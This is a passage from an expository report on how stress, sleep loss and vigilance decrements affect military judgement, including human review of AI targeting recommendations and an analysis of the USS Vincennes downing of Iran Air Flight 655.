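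*Stress Diminishes Our Capacity to Sense New Dangers*, from Neuroscience News, describes an experiment in which participants first learned that some images came with electric shocks and others were safe. On the second day, a previously safe image began to come with shocks. People under stress changed their responses less than the control group did. This reduced flexibility could lead a sentry under stress to keep treating a road as safe after it has become dangerous.

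A meta-analysis by the psychologists Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand, also from 2016, covered 32 studies of decisions under uncertainty. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* reports that they found a significant effect of stress only where seeking rewards and taking risks was a bad strategy. Starcke and Brand suggested that stress may alter dopamine release, so that people favour large, immediate rewards over possible losses, or may weaken prefrontal control, so that people choose without considering every option. The second explanation matches what Keinan observed.

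This evidence does not show that stress generally makes people reckless. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* lists experiments in which stressed men took more risks and stressed women fewer, others in which men became more cautious, and others with no difference between the sexes. In *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion*, Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues (2014) put 55 of 75 young adults under stress, then gave all 75 lotteries with real money. Stress affected choices when participants knew the odds, but not their dislike of lotteries with unknown odds. Since commanders rarely know the odds, results from games with stated probabilities may be a poor guide to their behaviour.

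The type of stress studied also limits these findings. According to *Association of Exercise with Inhibitory Control and Prefrontal Brain Activity*, cortisol rises most when people must perform, cannot control the situation and fear the judgement of others. The standard laboratory procedure, the Trier Social Stress Test, therefore has participants give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of a critical audience. The stress this causes may be more like that of briefing a critical superior than that of coming under fire.

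Research on military personnel has begun to use more relevant decisions. *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* (2024) deals with soldiers who must identify threats from poor information. It cites earlier experiments in which people expecting an electric shock interpreted ambiguous, surprised faces more negatively. If soldiers under stress interpret an ambiguous figure at a checkpoint the same way, their criterion would move towards "target" even if d′ stayed the same.

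### When stress does no harm, and the inverted U

Some people perform as well or better under stress, such as the soldiers who stayed to repair the radio in HumRRO's canyon study. *Assessment of the Levels of Oxidative Stress, Muscle Damage, and Psychomotor Abilities* reports that special-forces soldiers divided their attention better after 24 and 48 hours of survival training than before it, though practice at the test may explain part of the gain. In *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* (2023), stress briefly helped people switch between tasks, contrary to what the 2016 meta-analysis suggests. *Acute stress impacts reaction times in older but not in young adults* (2023) found no effect of stress on young adults' speed in a task that required ignoring distracting symbols.

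Textbooks often explain such mixed results with an inverted-U curve, in which performance improves as arousal rises, reaches a peak and then declines. Almost any result fits this curve after the fact. A researcher can place the person left of the peak if stress improved performance, right of it if stress harmed performance, and at the same height on opposite sides for the two measurements if nothing changed. To predict a result, the researcher would need to know where the peak lies for that person and task, and how aroused the person will be.

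There is also no single quantity to put on the horizontal axis. Heart rate, cortisol and reported fear often disagree, and equally aroused people can respond differently depending on whether they are in a challenge state or a threat state. The vertical axis has a similar problem because, if Shields and colleagues are right, the same stress makes a person worse at holding information in mind but better at stopping an action. Each skill would then need its own curve. Easterbrook's account is more useful because it makes a falsifiable prediction that stress should harm the use of secondary cues before it harms the use of central ones.

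### Stress exposure training

Practice in calm conditions often does not carry over to stressful ones. Driskell and Johnston cite research showing that, for some tasks, ordinary training failed to improve performance under stress. Their alternative, stress exposure training, has three steps:

1. Trainees learn what stressors to expect, how their bodies will react and which errors people typically make.
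2. They practise specific skills, such as directing attention, sharing time between tasks and making decisions.
3. They use these skills in conditions that gradually approach those of the real job.

The crew of a warship's combat information centre, who track aircraft and ships, would cover noise and time pressure in the first step. In the second, they would learn to handle several tasks at once, and in the third, they would go through increasingly difficult simulations. The difficulty has to increase gradually because such training seems to work only if trainees experience success, and a crew overwhelmed on the first day may learn mainly that it can't cope.

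The method grew out of stress inoculation training, a clinical treatment for phobias, pain and anger. *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) pooled 37 studies of this treatment with 1,837 participants. The table shows the correlation r between receiving the training and the outcome. A larger r means a larger benefit.

| Outcome | Number of tests | r |
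|---|---|---|
| Less anxiety about the particular task | 19 | 0.51 |
| Less anxiety in general at the time | 40 | 0.37 |
| Better performance | 11 | 0.30 |

With groups of equal size, an r of 0.30 corresponds to a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, and the average trained person would outperform roughly 73% of untrained people. That would be a substantial benefit for an armed force, but the evidence for it is thin. Only one of the 11 performance tests took place outside a laboratory, and many of the studies concerned fear of exams or public speaking. Among people with normal levels of anxiety, who probably resemble soldiers more closely, the correlation with performance was 0.24.

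More sessions reduced anxiety further but did not improve performance further. Imagining the stressful situation reduced anxiety about the task more than acting it out did (0.61 against 0.27), but acting it out improved performance more (0.48 against 0.16). A force that judged a course by how confident its graduates felt could therefore choose the version that improves performance less. Saunders and colleagues could not test the value of gradually increasing the stress, because too few studies had done it.

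McClernon, McCauley and colleagues (2011), in *Stress Training Improves Performance During a Stressful Flight*, tested whether stress training in a simulator improves performance in a real aircraft. They taught 30 people who had never flown to hold a heading and make turns in a simulator. Half then put one foot in ice-cold water while hearing advice to breathe normally, ignore the distraction and attend closely to the flight limits. They practised flying with the foot still in the water. The others spent the same time in the simulator without the cold water. After a break of about ten minutes, all 30 made ten turns in a small aeroplane using a single instrument display. The stress-trained group flew better, as shown by both the aircraft's data and ratings from instructors who did not know which training each person had received.

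The training combined cold water with advice to watch the flight limits, so either could have produced the gain. The advice might have helped even without stress. The flight followed so soon after the training that the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts. Steady flying is also a control skill, and a person could keep an aircraft level and still misidentify what was in front of it.

The trial does show a benefit carrying over from cold water to the quite different stress of a first flight. Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001), in *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, had already found in the laboratory that people who trained for one stressor and one task kept the benefit when they faced a new stressor and when they did a new task. This is encouraging, because no instructor can anticipate everything that will happen in war. But two laboratory stressors probably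 resemble each other more than either resembles shellfire, and the rules on consent prevent researchers from testing directly whether the benefit carries over that far.

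## What sleep loss and long watches do to judgement

Sleep loss impairs people even when they have plenty to do, so a soldier who has been awake for three days may miss something on a screen. A long watch with almost nothing to do can also impair someone who slept well, and he may miss something after watching the same quiet screen for three hours. In long operations the same person often faces both sleep loss and long watches, because hours of inactivity separate the dangerous moments.

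US military guidance on GulfLINK (1996), the Pentagon's online archive on the 1991 Gulf War, warns that commanders and their control staff are especially likely to miss sleep in continuous operations. It adds that sleep loss impairs decision-making before it impairs physical performance. An officer who still walks and talks normally may therefore already be making poor decisions.

### Navy SEAL trainees in Hell Week

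Some of the most detailed measurements come from Hell Week, a week of round-the-clock training that candidates for the SEALs, the US Navy's special forces, must complete. In *The Use of Caffeine to Enhance Cognitive Performance, Reaction Time, Vigilance* (1997), Tharion, Shukitt-Hale and colleagues tested 68 trainees who had slept for an hour and a half in the previous 72 hours. They randomly gave each man a pill containing 0, 100, 200 or 300 mg of caffeine, without telling him the dose. They tested him about an hour after he took it and again at 8 to 10 hours, and compared the results with his scores from before Hell Week.

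In the test closest to a watchkeeper's job, the trainees looked for a faint dot that appeared on a laptop screen for two seconds at random moments over 15 minutes. They detected 90% of the dots before Hell Week and 53% after three days, averaged over all four groups. False alarms, when they pressed the key but there was no dot, nearly tripled by the first test and then rose from 49 to 149 by the second. The computer also counted very late responses as false alarms, but a session had only 20 dots, so late responses can explain few of them.

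The trainees' hits fell while their false alarms rose, so they had lost sensitivity and not just shifted their criterion. Ordering them to be more careful would therefore not have solved the problem.

Performance also declined on the other computer tests. The table gives the change from before Hell Week to the first test, except in the first row, which covers both tests.

| Task | Change |
|---|---|
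| Press one of four keys to show where a signal appeared | Failures to respond within a second rose 20- to 33-fold |
| See a pattern of 64 coloured squares, then pick it out from a near-copy | Correct answers fell 16%, response time rose 42% |
| Learn a sequence of 12 key presses by trial and error | Errors rose 23%, time to finish rose 63% |

The near-copy differed from the original in only two squares, so the task somewhat resembles comparing an old satellite image with a new one. The failures to respond fit a long-standing account of sleep loss, in which a tired person performs almost normally except during lapses, when they fall asleep for a few seconds and stop responding. A lapse is most dangerous with a human on the loop, because the machine then goes ahead if the person doesn't object within a few seconds.

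Caffeine reduced the losses. The number of dots missed rose significantly less among trainees who took 300 mg than among those who took the placebo, and this advantage was still present 8 to 10 hours later. A dose of 200 mg worked almost as well, and the researchers recommended it because it carried less risk of side effects. Caffeine did not reliably improve memory for the patterns, nor did it reliably improve shooting, which had also deteriorated during the week.

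The benefit of caffeine is fairly secure, because the researchers assigned the doses at random. The harm from sleep loss is harder to isolate, since everyone went through Hell Week and no rested group took the tests on the same nights. The study probably understates the total harm, because it left out members of the original class of 89 who had not lasted until Wednesday night. The team also tried to record alertness between test sessions with wrist monitors that sounded a tone about 20 times an hour. But the monitors were not waterproof, the trainees spent part of that night paddling about 12 miles, and more than half the monitors had stopped working within three and a half hours.

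### Separating sleep loss from other strains

Hard exercises can dehydrate soldiers as well as deprive them of sleep. In one 53-hour exercise in the heat, 31 officers from an elite US Army unit slept for three hours on average. Their vigilance, reaction time, attention, memory and reasoning all deteriorated. They also lost 4.1 kg, most of it water, and dehydration can impair thinking too. When everyone is both tired and dehydrated, researchers can't tell whether the two effects add up or make each other worse. To find out, they would need four groups, with and without sleep loss, in hot and in mild conditions.

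Another team ran an exercise closer to laboratory conditions. Thirteen volunteers did road marches, battle drills and land navigation with little sleep or food, and the team compared their scores with those from a control period. The volunteers became worse at detecting visual signals, choosing quickly between responses and remembering patterns, but they shot as well as before. A unit that judged its soldiers' fitness for duty by their shooting could therefore miss a serious decline in their ability to notice a target. The SEAL trainees' shooting did deteriorate, so marksmanship may hold up only until the strain becomes extreme.

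An experiment at West Point came closer to isolating the effect of sleep. The University of Texas at Austin's *Sleep deprivation negatively affects split second decision making, study shows* (2009) describes a task in which 49 cadets had to combine several pieces of information into one quick judgement, as a soldier does when deciding whether someone is an enemy or on his own side. The cadets did the task twice, 24 hours apart. The 28 who slept in between improved from 74% correct to 78.3%, while the accuracy of the 21 who stayed awake fell by 2.4%.

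Drowsiness at the second session may not explain the whole gap, because sleep also helps people retain a skill they practised the day before, and the cadets who stayed awake could have missed that benefit. The difference matters for a reviewer with years of practice, who would be vulnerable to drowsiness but has no new skill to consolidate. Testing the sleep-deprived cadets again after a full night's sleep would have helped to separate the two explanations.

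Individuals also differ from the average. *Military tactical adaptive decision making during simulated military operational stress* (2023) reports that personality, resilience, aerobic fitness and neurocognitive function all influenced soldiers' tactical decisions under simulated stress. Researchers cannot assign these traits at random, so something else, such as experience, may explain the apparent effect of any of them. Even so, a commander cannot assume that two people who have been awake for the same number of hours are equally fit to decide.

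### Changing course when tired

For a long time, laboratory studies found that sleep loss had surprisingly little effect on complex thinking. *The impact of sleep deprivation on decision making*, a review, suggests that complex logical tasks with fixed rules hold people's interest, so tired participants make an extra effort and do as well as rested ones. Performance falls more on simple tasks because they are dull. The extra effort is not enough when people must deal with the unexpected, revise a plan, ignore distractions or communicate well.

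Washington State University's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* describes an experiment in which participants learned a rule for responding and researchers then reversed it. Rested participants adapted within 8 to 16 trials, while sleep-deprived participants had almost no success in 40. This difference is much larger than in most studies of sleep loss, probably because participants had to abandon a rule they had learned rather than just apply it.

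Checking a machine's recommendations against a list follows fixed rules, so a tired reviewer may do it competently as long as the machine makes familiar kinds of errors. The difficulty begins when conditions change. If an enemy starts moving launchers in civilian lorries, for example, a label that used to be reliable no longer is, and the reviewer has to stop trusting it. The participants could at least see that their old answers had begun to fail, whereas someone approving strikes may hear nothing about the result for days.

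### Moral reasoning with little sleep

In *The Impact of Partial Sleep Deprivation on Moral Reasoning in Military Officers* (2010), Olsen, Pallesen and Eid had 71 Norwegian officer cadets judge five dilemmas both when rested and when short of sleep. For the sleep-deprived condition, the cadets slept about two and a half hours a night for five days, according to *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work*. Some cadets took the rested test first and others second, so that practice would not favour either condition.

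The main measure was the P-score, which rises with the weight a person gives to general principles, such as justice, when deciding what matters in a dilemma. Lack of sleep severely impaired this kind of reasoning. Cadets who scored highest when rested lost the most, but some of that larger drop would have occurred without any sleep loss, because people who score unusually high on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next. Part of the study also took place on field exercises, where physical strain may have contributed to the impairment.

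The night-work study found a change in the same direction after a much milder schedule, though it was considerably smaller than among the cadets. Participants gave less weight to principles and more to following established norms at night than in the daytime. If the pattern holds for targeting staff, a tired reviewer may still ask whether a strike followed the procedure but give less thought to whether the procedure suits the case.

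A lower P-score means people give different reasons, but they may still reach the same decision. *The effects of 53 hours of sleep deprivation on moral judgment* examined the decisions themselves and found that sleep loss made participants slower to answer emotionally charged dilemmas and more willing to call a difficult action appropriate. Decisions changed less in people with high emotional intelligence. Killgore, who led the work, cautioned in the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's *Sleep deprivation affects moral judgment* that the results did not show a decline in morality.

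*Battlefield ethics training* cites evidence that people short of sleep are also less likely to recognise that a situation raises a moral issue. This could matter more for oversight than slow deliberation, because a reviewer who doesn't notice the moral issue will approve the strike at the usual speed.

### The vigilance decrement

The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare signals as a watch goes on, and it affects even well-rested people. Psychologists explain it in two main ways. According to the under-stimulation account, a monotonous display gives the watchkeeper too little to respond to, so arousal sinks and attention drifts. According to the depletion account, sustained attention takes effort and uses up a limited capacity faster than the watchkeeper can restore it. Adding activity to the display should help if the cause is under-stimulation, but tire the watchkeeper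 even sooner if it is depletion.

Caffeine studies give some support to the under-stimulation account, which holds that watchkeepers need more arousal. A 200 mg dose improved detection in rested volunteers who watched a radar-like display for two hours. In a simulated sentry task, the same dose helped soldiers detect targets faster without reducing their shooting accuracy. However, a stimulant might also help someone sustain an effort, so these results could fit the depletion account too.

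Tharion and colleagues also compare two tasks. In the Wilkinson test, a standard vigilance test, people listen for signals that make up only 2% of the sounds, and they typically detect about half of them. In a different 90-minute task, 22% of the events were signals. Participants detected about 90% of them, and caffeine made no difference. Tharion and colleagues suggest that frequent responding made this task less monotonous, but its signals may also have been clearer. Settling the matter would require an experiment that varied only the proportion of signals.

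Reviewing AI recommendations doesn't quite fit either account. A person who approves a target every few minutes has plenty to read and click on, so the work is not monotonous in the usual sense. But the signal the reviewer must detect is a machine error, and hours or days may pass between errors. The reviewer can therefore be busy enough to tire and still get almost no practice at finding them.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

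People miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, even if the signals are just as easy to see. Inattention explains only part of this. When nearly everything is harmless, a doubtful case is probably harmless too, so a sensible observer requires more evidence before raising an alarm.

Signal detection theory shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 recommendations with the same sensitivity as the analyst in the earlier examples (d′ = 2.12) and sets the criterion to minimise the total number of misses and false alarms.

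| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Wrong recommendations | Caught | Missed | Sound recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 509 | 491 | 162 |
| 1% | 100 | 13 | 87 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 10 | Fewer than 1 | About 10 | Fewer than 1 |

The more accurate machine is still safer, because fewer wrong recommendations get through. But the reviewer catches a much smaller share of its errors, falling from about half when the machine is wrong one time in ten to about one in 70 when it is wrong one time in a thousand, even though the reviewer is alert and conscientious and examines every file. An armed force that argues for a system by citing both its accuracy and the human check on it should therefore not assume that the check is as effective as it was with a less accurate machine.

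A wrong strike on a school is worse than an unnecessary query, so the reviewer should give more weight to avoiding the strike. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, weighting a missed error 99 times as heavily as a needless rejection would return the criterion to the midpoint. Over 10,000 recommendations, the reviewer would then catch 86 of the 100 errors but also reject about 1,430 sound recommendations, or roughly 17 for every error caught, which a commander in a hurry may not tolerate for long.

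These figures assume the reviewer knows the error rate and adjusts to it perfectly. Real reviewers may adjust less, which would help them catch rare errors. They also get tired and bored, which lowers sensitivity and would make the figures worse.

### Breaks, sleep and practice signals

Under both accounts of the vigilance decrement, a break should help, but the accounts differ on what the watchkeeper should do during it. If he was under-stimulated, a livelier task should be enough, but if sustained attention has depleted him, he needs rest. A rota that moves people straight from the radar screen to a busy planning desk would therefore work under the first account but might fail under the second.

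Short laboratory tests are a poor basis for deciding how long a watch should be. Tharion and colleagues note that brief vigilance tests are less sensitive to caffeine than long ones, probably because monotony takes time to have an effect. So a person who passes a 15-minute test may still perform badly in the third hour of a watch.

Supervisors could counteract the effect of rarity by planting practice signals among the real ones. In the example above, suppose planted errors raised the share of wrong recommendations from 1% to 10% and the reviewer could not tell them from real errors. The reviewer would then catch about 51% of the real errors instead of 13%, but would reject 1.8% of the sound recommendations instead of 0.06%. Planted errors would also add to the workload, and if the depletion account is right, some of the gain would disappear during a long shift.

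A few hours of daytime sleep can be part of a workable schedule for exhausted people. In *Caffeine improves reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning during extended periods*, Kamimori, McLellan and colleagues (2014) kept 20 special-forces personnel awake for three successive nights, with four hours of sleep each afternoon. Repeated 200 mg doses of caffeine improved their reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning. This does not show whether four hours of sleep was too little, because caffeine also helps people who are fully rested.

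The quality of sleep matters as well as its length. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly disturbed people during the night but let them sleep for nearly the normal total time. The sleep did not improve their alertness or performance the next day, even when the disturbances were so slight that they showed up only in brain-wave recordings. This may explain why commanders who followed Army researchers' advice to sleep sometimes complained that a four-hour nap had done nothing for them. Sleep in combat is often short and intermittent, according to GulfLINK, so a rota based on hours in bed will overestimate how rested people are. Sleeping somewhere quiet may help people more than sleeping an extra hour near radios and loudspeakers.

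Recovery can also take longer than one night. Since the early 1970s, FFI, the Norwegian defence research institute, has studied military cadets on a combat course with hard exertion, little food and little sleep. It reports that their sleep takes about a week to return to normal. This finding is about sleep patterns, not judgement, but it gives planners a reason not to put a crew back on targeting duty the morning after a comparably hard week.

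## How experienced commanders recognise a situation

In Berkun's experiments, experienced soldiers did better than trainees when they believed they were in danger. The American psychologist Gary Klein developed an influential account of what experience adds by studying the commanders of firefighting companies in the 1980s. He and his colleagues found that the commanders usually thought of only one option, which was enough. Because a fire leaves little time to list and weigh options, the researchers had expected commanders to narrow the choice to two and compare those.

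### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, describes this as a recognition-primed decision. It has four steps:

1. The commander notices cues and matches them to a type of situation he already knows.
2. The match brings to mind an action that usually works in that type of situation.
3. He imagines carrying out the action here and looks for the point where it would go wrong.
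4. If he finds no serious problem, he acts. If he finds one, he adjusts the action, and if he can't easily fix it, he drops it and imagines the next most plausible one.

Suppose a company commander sees his lead vehicle hit at a bend in the road. He recognises an ambush and thinks of sending a platoon round the left flank. He pictures the platoon crossing the stream there, realises that its vehicles would get stuck, and sends it round the right instead, without ever scoring the two routes against each other.

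The commander takes the first action that works, which may not be the best one, so the method depends on good first ideas. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Klein and Kahneman, a leading sceptic of expert judgement, trace this part of the theory to research on chess. Grandmasters quickly see the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never consider the best ones. Researchers estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and needs about ten years of serious play to learn them.

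Keinan's threatened students also answered before they had considered every alternative, so to an observer they would have looked much like Klein's fire commanders. Counting the options a person considers therefore isn't enough to tell whether skill or fear led them to consider so few.

### The critical decision method

Klein's team built the model from interviews. In the critical decision method, an interviewer asks an expert for a difficult case he handled himself, draws up a timeline with him and marks each decision he made. The interviewer then goes back to each decision and asks what the expert noticed, what he expected to happen next and what a beginner would have missed.

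The method is useful because experts often can't explain their judgements when asked directly. Kahneman and Klein give the example of nurses in a newborn intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. Researchers asked them about particular babies and identified a range of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which researchers used to create a course for new nurses.

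*Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments* (Kaempf, Klein and colleagues, 1996) applied this approach to warships. In 1993, Kaempf and two colleagues completed an analysis of the captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's sensors and weapons on the captain's behalf. When these officers were working out what was happening, 87% of their exchanges of information involved matching features of the situation to something they had met before. Another 12% involved building a story to explain events that fitted nothing familiar.

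These shares describe how officers assessed a situation, not how they chose a response. They also don't show how often the officers were right, because an officer can match features and still mistake an airliner for a fighter.

### Describing expertise and testing it

Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking their colleagues or by looking for a record of success. These methods can separate a respected commander from a mediocre one, but a lucky commander may also have a good record. A stricter test is to compare the expert's judgements with the best judgements anyone could make from the same information.

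Kahneman and Klein describe a test of 29 clinicians who diagnosed patients from personality-test scores. A researcher built a statistical formula to imitate each clinician, then tested both on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, because people apply their own rules inconsistently. An expert who outperforms every colleague can therefore still make poor use of the evidence.

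Shattuck and Lewis Miller point out that this research describes how practitioners decide rather than how they should, and that it concentrates on people and pays little attention to the technology they use. The US Army nevertheless adopted parts of the research in its 2003 manual on command. Because doctrine prescribes how officers should decide, it needs evidence that recognition produces better plans than the formal method, in which a staff draws up several courses of action and compares them against agreed criteria.

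A fair comparison would randomly assign experienced staffs to one method or the other, give them the same problem and the same amount of time, and have judges score the plans without knowing which method produced them. Pascual and Henderson met part of this standard by studying how British command staff used decision strategies in controlled simulations. But if staff choose their own strategy, they may rely on recognition mostly for easy problems, which would make recognition look more effective than it is.

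Researchers have also tested the recognition-primed model in the laboratory, for example by studying how skilled chess players generate options. Unlike commanders, however, chess players can see the whole board, and their opponents cannot disguise one piece as another.

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner carrying about 290 people over the Persian Gulf. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once and controls the ship's missiles. Investigators could compare the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes, and their findings appear in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

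The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that the Iranian military also used. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment onto the floor of the command centre. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he learned that the aircraft might be a threat. The missiles hit it about seven minutes after the ship's radar first detected it.

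| | Ship's recorded data | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder code | Mode III, 6760, throughout | Mode II, 1100, which Iranian F-14 fighters used |
| Height | Climbing throughout, 12,950 feet at missile launch | Descending, 7,800 feet |
| Speed | 385 knots at missile launch | 445 knots |
| Route | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway, 3 to 4 miles from the centre line | Leaving its route and turning to attack |

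A transponder is a device on an aircraft that answers a radio signal with a code. The investigators concluded that an operator had selected the airliner on his screen but left his equipment sending signals to the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the Mode II reply. The operator thought the reply came from the airliner and reported it as an F-14.

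The error about height is harder to explain. Reports to the captain were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. A petty officer then began calling out that it was descending, although the readout on his console would have shown it climbing. He may have confused height with distance. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone certain he is watching an attack unconsciously distorts the data to fit.

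The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the correct height on his console but didn't check it. He later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, but they may not have reached that view independently. Suppose a crew member is three times as likely to report a descent when an aircraft is descending as when it is climbing. Four independent reports would multiply the odds of a descent by 3⁴, or 81. If three of the four are repeating the first, the odds only triple.

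In Klein's model, the mistake came at the first step, recognising the situation. The cues fitted an attack: the aircraft came from a base to which Iran had just moved F-14s, it flew towards the ship during a battle, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. Imagining the response would not have exposed the mistake, because that step tests whether the action will work, as the missiles did, and not whether the commander has understood the situation.

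A commander can still discover a wrong match if the situation develops unexpectedly. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but held off, partly because the aircraft was not emitting the radar signals of a fighter. But fighters can fly with their radar off, military aircraft can send Mode III codes, and an attacker might hide in an airway, so almost anything the airliner did was compatible with an attack. Its silence was also weaker evidence of an attack than it seemed, because according to the fleet's own briefing, neither Iranian military aircraft nor airliners would answer on the military distress frequency.

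One officer stood up and told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members thought it was an airliner, and their captain judged it no threat. His decision was easier than Rogers's because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in the gun battle.

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the height reports mattered. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought they were probably not decisive, while the general in charge of US forces in the region thought the last one might have been. Both supported Rogers's decision, and the chairman mainly blamed Iran, although the investigators had found that the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the gun battle. The verdict on the captain therefore warrants more caution than the data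 from the tapes.

The Department of Defense investigation of the Vincennes contradicts Kahn and colleagues, who write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. They use the case to illustrate the harm that algorithm aversion can do. The investigation's chairman wrote that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify an aircraft's type, which remained a matter for human judgement. An automatic rule labelled some aircraft as assumed enemies, but only at speeds of at least 1,150 knots. An operator labelled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every aircraft coming from Iran. Another mistakenly tagged it as an F-14 on the large screen, so the crew saw their own error displayed as information.

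The recorded data fit an airliner, and the investigators thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the data alone. They noted that any aircraft can send a Mode III signal, so the signal does not identify an airliner, although Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* calls it a civilian signal. The crew misread and overlooked correct data rather than rejecting a recommendation, so teaching them to trust recommendations would have made no difference. Showing the aircraft's altitude where the captain could see it might have made one.

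### Tactical Decision Making Under Stress

The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time. The chairman recommended adding an indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and separating crucial information from the rest. The regional commander suggested that the Navy measure the effects of stress on crews and include them in battle simulations. The Navy then started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS).

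Researchers built a simulated command centre with six linked consoles, one for each team member, and recorded what each person did during a scenario. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski) reports early results and lessons. The programme also produced a decision-support system with six display modules, designed around how captains and tactical action officers already made decisions. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, 1996) discusses the reasoning behind such aids. The displays were meant to help officers judge whether a situation was developing as they thought, prompt the team for information that would resolve an ambiguity, and reduce how much each person had to keep in mind.

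A display of this kind might have helped on the Vincennes by showing the aircraft's steady climb next to the claim that it was an F-14. But if a crew starts by assuming that an aircraft is hostile, a display that only speeds up matching could produce both more hits and more false alarms. A good test would therefore include airliners that behave oddly and attackers that behave normally, and count both missed attackers and false alarms.

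The programme's training drew on the stress exposure method that Driskell and Johnston described. Most of the evidence for such training comes from laboratories, and the Navy can't tell from it how many mistaken engagements the training would prevent.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. They concluded that it deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain cues that reliably go with what is happening or what will happen next, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a broad consensus that expertise emerges only under particular conditions.

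A person's confidence is a poor substitute for checking these conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling persisted. Confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together, so people can become very sure of an error when several reports repeat it.

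Kahneman and Klein say that warfare, like poker, has regular cues but also a great deal of uncertainty, so good moves improve the odds without guaranteeing success. This is reasonable for war in general, but individual military tasks differ in how well they meet the two conditions.

In air defence, an aircraft's height, speed and route give some information about what it is, but an enemy has reason to fake them. Iranian military aircraft had used every type of transponder code and sometimes followed airline routes. Feedback was also scarce. The Vincennes had not been in combat before that day, and US ships' peacetime experience in the Gulf did not reflect the air traffic there. In the month before the shooting, they challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and two were airliners, although more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the area each week. An operator could easily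 learn from this that an aircraft worth challenging was military.

Exercises can supply more practice, but they may teach crews to rely on the wrong cue. In an exercise off the Philippines two months earlier, the crew had picked out 17 attacking aircraft from other military and civilian traffic, mainly by using Mode IV, a coded signal that identifies friendly military aircraft. Mode IV can't distinguish an airliner from an enemy fighter, because neither sends it. Real engagements are too rare to provide enough practice, and some, such as the Patriot losses of 2003, are mistakes.

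Targeting involves several skills that people learn under different conditions. A review that Kahneman and Klein cite found real expertise among photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts. Someone who identifies a vehicle in a photograph can often find out whether he was right, while an analyst judging what an enemy intends may wait months for an ambiguous answer. An officer who is good at recognising missile launchers may feel just as sure judging whether a building is still in military use, even though he has never learned how often he is wrong about that.

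Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to predict which patients would develop typhoid. His predictions came true because he felt patients' tongues without washing his hands and infected them himself. If a force recorded everyone it killed as an enemy, its records would be just as worthless as evidence of how accurately it identified enemies.

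Judging AI output requires another skill, which is recognising when the software is wrong. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors often look plausible, so the cues may be weak. A software update can change which errors occur and make the old cues useless. Reviewers also rarely learn which of their approvals were mistakes. A commander with twenty years' service may well notice that a recommendation conflicts with what he knows about the area, but those years have not taught him to recognise when the software has misread an image. He could begin to learn if trainers showed him past outputs from the current version, told him immediately whether each was correct, and repeated the exercise after every update.

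Poor conditions for intuition do not by themselves justify letting software decide. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. Mechanical rules beat human judgement in 63 of them, did about equally well in 65 and did worse in eight. But such rules need a body of similar cases, a measurable outcome and fairly stable conditions, and an enemy will change the conditions on purpose.

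When people lack good reason to trust either intuition or software, they need a deliberate way to look for mistakes. Klein proposes a "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member spends two minutes writing down why. Rogers did not have two minutes to spare with the aircraft closing on his ship, but a staff preparing a target list before a war begins can usually spend that long on every site.

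## Deciding whether to shoot

Captain Rogers had more than three minutes to decide about one aircraft, but a soldier who meets a stranger in a doorway may have only a second. He may fail to tell an armed person from an unarmed one, or an enemy from a friend. Or he may recognise a friend, but too late to stop a shot he has already begun.

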